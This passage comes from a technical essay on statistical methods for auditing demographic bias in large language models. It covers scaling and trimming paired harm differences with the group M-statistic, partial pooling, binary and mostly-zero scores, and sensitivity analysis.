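Only independent prompts count toward the sample size. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has about two billion data points, but it averages the scores for each entity before testing, so its sample size is the number of entities. Vohra and Ravikiran had only 12 different applications in each area, so an estimate of how much results vary between applications would have an error of about 21%, no matter how many names they added.

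No source sets a minimum number of prompts for estimating the group M-statistic. Fifty independent prompts per group seems enough if the statistic is used as a cap, but using it as a divisor probably requires closer to 200.

### Harm in meaningful units

Often it is best not to standardise the gap between groups at all. The American Psychological Association, as quoted in the University of Melbourne's *What is an effect size?*, usually prefers unstandardised measures when the units mean something in practice, such as cigarettes smoked per day. Refusals and police priority levels also have practical meaning, and a gap of half a priority level means the same thing for every group.

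Reporting both forms can still help. Vohra and Ravikiran give the hiring advantage for Black applicants as 0.047 points on a five-point scale and as 0.04 standard deviations. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, probably in large part because some applications were stronger than others. The standardised figure therefore shows that the advantage was tiny compared with ordinary differences between candidates.

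A judge's rating from 0 to 100 is harder to interpret, because a rise from 10 to 20 may not be as bad as one from 80 to 90. Dividing by a standard deviation doesn't solve this, because it rescales the whole range evenly.

Evaluators can also use a common scale that doesn't come from the groups they are comparing. They might take a standard deviation from an earlier pilot, or set a cap of 50 points because they consider any larger difference equally unacceptable. An extreme prompt in one group can't inflate a scale chosen beforehand. But a cap that is too low would clip a real disparity, just as a shared median does.

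### Measuring groups with different rulers

The main objection to group-specific scales is that they measure each group in different units. This is a good objection to dividing each group's disparity by that group's spread, which gave groups D and E equal results although D's disparity was ten times as large.

Dividing by a group's own standard deviation also makes the disparity look smaller when the model behaves more erratically. Suppose a group has a mean paired difference of 4 points and a standard deviation of 4, giving a standardised disparity of 1. If an update makes the model less predictable for this group and the standard deviation rises to 16, the standardised disparity falls to 0.25. Users in the group still receive as much extra harm on average, and more of them receive very harmful answers.

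The group M-statistic mostly avoids the problem because it restores the original units after trimming, but the caps still differ between groups. Group C's cap is 3 points and group D's is 36, so a 25-point difference counts in full for D but as only 3 points for C. The same harmful answer counts for less in a group that the model usually treats well. This is defensible in a summary of typical treatment but a poor way to add up total harm, so the evaluator should list the most extreme prompts separately, with their full scores.

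### Partial pooling of scales

For small groups, a compromise is to apply partial pooling to the scales themselves, drawing each group's scale towards a common one. One version uses logarithms, so that doubling and halving count equally:

$$\log \tilde h_g = w_g \log h_{g0} + (1-w_g)\log h_*, \qquad w_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 1.36/n_g}.$$

Here $h_{g0}$ is the group's median absolute difference, $h_*$ is the typical scale across groups, $n_g$ is the group's number of prompts, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the groups' true log scales. The sampling variance of $\log h_{g0}$ is roughly $1.36/n_g$ for normally distributed data. If $\tau$ is 0.5, the weight on the group's own scale is 65% with ten prompts and 97% with 200.

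Group C has ten prompts and a median of 1, and group D has five prompts and a median of 12. The next table uses the geometric mean of the two medians, about 3.5, as the common scale.

| Method | Cap for group C | Cap for group D | Trimmed mean of group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group scales | 3 | 36 | 10.4 |
| Partial pooling, $\tau = 1$ | 3.5 | 28 | 10.4 |
| Partial pooling, $\tau = 0.1$ | 9.5 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
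| Shared median | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |

Even with $\tau$ at 0.1, group D keeps most of its disparity because the common scale weights groups equally, whereas the shared median weights prompts equally and so depends mostly on group C.

The evaluator can estimate $\tau$ from the data when there are many groups, but with only a few, the result depends heavily on an assumption about $\tau$. A $\tau$ of 0.1 implies that about 95% of groups have true scales within roughly 20% of the typical one, which is hard to believe of groups C and D. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating what such assumptions imply before fitting a model. They favor partial pooling for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, but their coding and reasoning example pools success rates, not spreads.

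Partial pooling also breaks the rule that a claim about one group should use only that group's data, so it is better suited to estimating disparities than to closed testing.

### Fixing the scale in advance

Anyone who sees the results before choosing a scale can influence the conclusion. Group D has a trimmed mean of 1.8 (p = 0.19) on the shared scale and a mean of 10.4 (p = 0.06) on its own scale. The model's developer could reasonably defend using the shared scale, and a critic could reasonably defend using the group's own. If each test has a false-positive rate of 5%, always reporting the lower p-value gives a rate of up to 10%.

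Vohra and Ravikiran show how to limit this freedom. They chose their main test before collecting data. After seeing that the ranking result was too uncertain, they collected 12,000 more ranked positions, but they disclosed this and kept the new data out of their 36 planned comparisons. They had also decided beforehand what size of disparity they wanted to rule out (0.067 rank positions).

They also found that every sample needs the same method. In an earlier version of the analysis, they used one statistical model for the original and additional data, and another for the two combined because the first did not converge. The additional data gave an interval five times as wide as the original data did, even though the additional sample was four times as large. The anomaly disappeared when they used one model throughout.

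For a group M-statistic, the plan should state the groups, the cap, the quantile used as the scale, and what happens if a scale is zero. The R Documentation page for *mscorev*, submax's scoring function, advises uncertain users to keep the defaults. *Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies Using Weighted M-Statistics* (Rosenbaum, 2022) suggests a different setting for matched pairs, which caps differences at twice the median and ignores those below half the median. On a shared scale, that setting could hide a small but steady disparity.

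An evaluator who can't settle these details in advance can choose them using only the absolute differences, and the sign-flipping test will still be valid.

### Yes-or-no harm

If harm is scored as yes or no, every paired difference is −1, 0 or 1, so trimming has no effect. A disparity can then only mean that more prompts have a difference of 1 than of −1.

Wilson (2026) points out in *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes* that a constant nonzero effect is implausible for binary outcomes. If the signal added 1 to every score, every baseline answer would have to be harmless and every answer with the signal would have to be harmful.

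The spread follows from two rates. If a share $b$ of prompts is harmful only with the signal and a share $c$ only without it, the disparity is $b-c$ and the standard deviation of the differences is $\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2}$. Here are two groups with 1,000 prompts each:

| | Harmful only with the signal | Harmful only without it | Disparity | Standard deviation | t statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
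| Group F | 30 | 10 | 2 percentage points | 0.20 | 3.2 |
| Group G | 210 | 190 | 2 percentage points | 0.63 | 1.0 |

Both groups have the same disparity, but the evidence is much stronger for group F. For group G, the model changed its behaviour on 40% of prompts, almost equally often in each direction. Giving the two counts for each group makes this clear, and a standardised disparity adds nothing useful.

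### Scores that are mostly zero

Graded scores with many zeros are harder to handle. If 60% of one group's differences are zero and 40% of another's are, only the first group has a median absolute difference of zero. Raising the quantile for that group alone would give the two groups different trimming rules, so the evaluator should use the same higher quantile within each group.

Rosenbaum notes that using the 95th percentile as the scale, with a cap of 1, is similar to trimming 5% of the differences. Suppose a group has 80 differences of 0, 18 of 2 and two of 80. Its 95th percentile is 2, so the cap reduces the mean from 1.96 to 0.4. If ten of the nonzero differences were 80 and the other ten were 2, the 95th percentile would be 80 and the mean would stay at 8.2. The choice of percentile determines how common a large difference must be before it counts in full. Reporting the share of nonzero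 differences and their typical size separately avoids the need to choose that threshold.

No choice of quantile helps if every difference is zero. In one part of Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, models ranked four applications that differed only in names signalling different races, and tied them every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties, and the models usually identified the task as a test of fairness. When every result is a tie, the evaluator needs a different test, such as ranking applications that also differ in quality.

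### From matched people to paired prompts

When the evaluator writes both versions of a prompt, the sensitivity parameter Γ is 1. This removes one reason for using group scales, since Fan and Small's evidence mainly concerns results that must withstand hidden bias. In the larger-effect half of their simulated situation 4, the true effect is 5 and the noise has heavy tails. With 25 pairs and Γ at 1, the expected test result there is about 2.5 standard deviations for raw differences, 3.2 for the shared scale and 2.9 for group scales. The shared scale gives the strongest test because it limits the heavy tails most, but its average trimmed difference is only about 1.7 points, compared with 4.8 for group scales. Group scales therefore measure the disparity more accurately in this case but detect it less reliably than the shared scale, whereas for group D the group scale was better at both.

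Even when Γ is 1, the signal may convey more than race. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that names carry socioeconomic associations, which their design can't separate from race. A higher Γ wouldn't account for this, because Γ describes who receives the signal, not what it contains. The evaluator would have to vary race and social class separately.

Demographic groups in an audit also often share their baseline prompts, whereas each pair in the malaria study belonged to one age group. Submax relies on this separation when it calculates how closely the tests are related. When groups share a baseline, one unusually harmful baseline answer lowers the paired difference for all of them. If the random errors in all versions are independent and equally large, the errors in two groups' paired differences have a correlation of 0.5. Group caps limit the effect of such an answer within each group, but submax's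 usual critical value no longer applies. A Bonferroni correction remains valid, though it is stricter than necessary.

Γ becomes relevant again if the evaluator uses logs of real conversations. Users who reveal their group may also ask different questions, and matching requests by topic won't remove every difference. In Wilson's example of 1,000 pairs, the outcome occurs only for the treated member in 70 pairs and only for the control in 30. If the outcomes were harmful answers in user logs, the evaluator could reject, for Γ up to about 1.6, the hypothesis that the signal affected no request.

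Wilson also considers a weaker hypothesis, that the treatment may have caused the outcome in some cases and prevented it in others, with no net increase. The evaluator could reject this hypothesis only up to a Γ of about 1.07. The logs contain one version of each request, so the evaluator doesn't know how the model would have answered the other version. Rerunning the requests with the signal added or removed would provide the missing answers and bring Γ back to 1.

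Fan and Small provide an R package, groupmscorev, and say their approach extends easily to other scoring procedures. No published AI evaluation appears to have used the group M-statistic, so its performance on harm scores is unknown.

### Choosing a scale

The following choices apply the statistical results to harm evaluations, where they are still untested.

| Situation | Suitable scale | What to report beside it |
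|---|---|---|
| Harm in meaningful units, such as priority levels | None | Raw disparity, spread by group, most extreme prompts |
| Yes-or-no harm | None | Disparity in percentage points, number of prompts harmful in only one version |
| Graded scores that are mostly zero | The same high quantile within each group, for trimming only | Raw disparity, share and typical size of nonzero differences, most extreme prompts |
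| Claim about one group, different spreads, about 50 or more independent prompts per group | Group scale for trimming, with results in original units | Raw disparity, spread by group, most extreme prompts |
| Different spreads but few prompts | Partially pooled scale for trimming | Raw disparity, spread by group, results with group and shared scales, most extreme prompts |
| Similar spreads and few prompts | Shared median for trimming | Raw disparity, spread by group, effect of leaving out each group, most extreme prompts |
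| Several harm measures combined into one score | One fixed scale per measure, the same for all groups | Raw disparity and spread by group on each measure, most extreme prompts |
| Logs of real users | As above for the type of score, with the test repeated at higher values of Γ | Raw disparity, spread by group, highest Γ at which the result holds, most extreme prompts |
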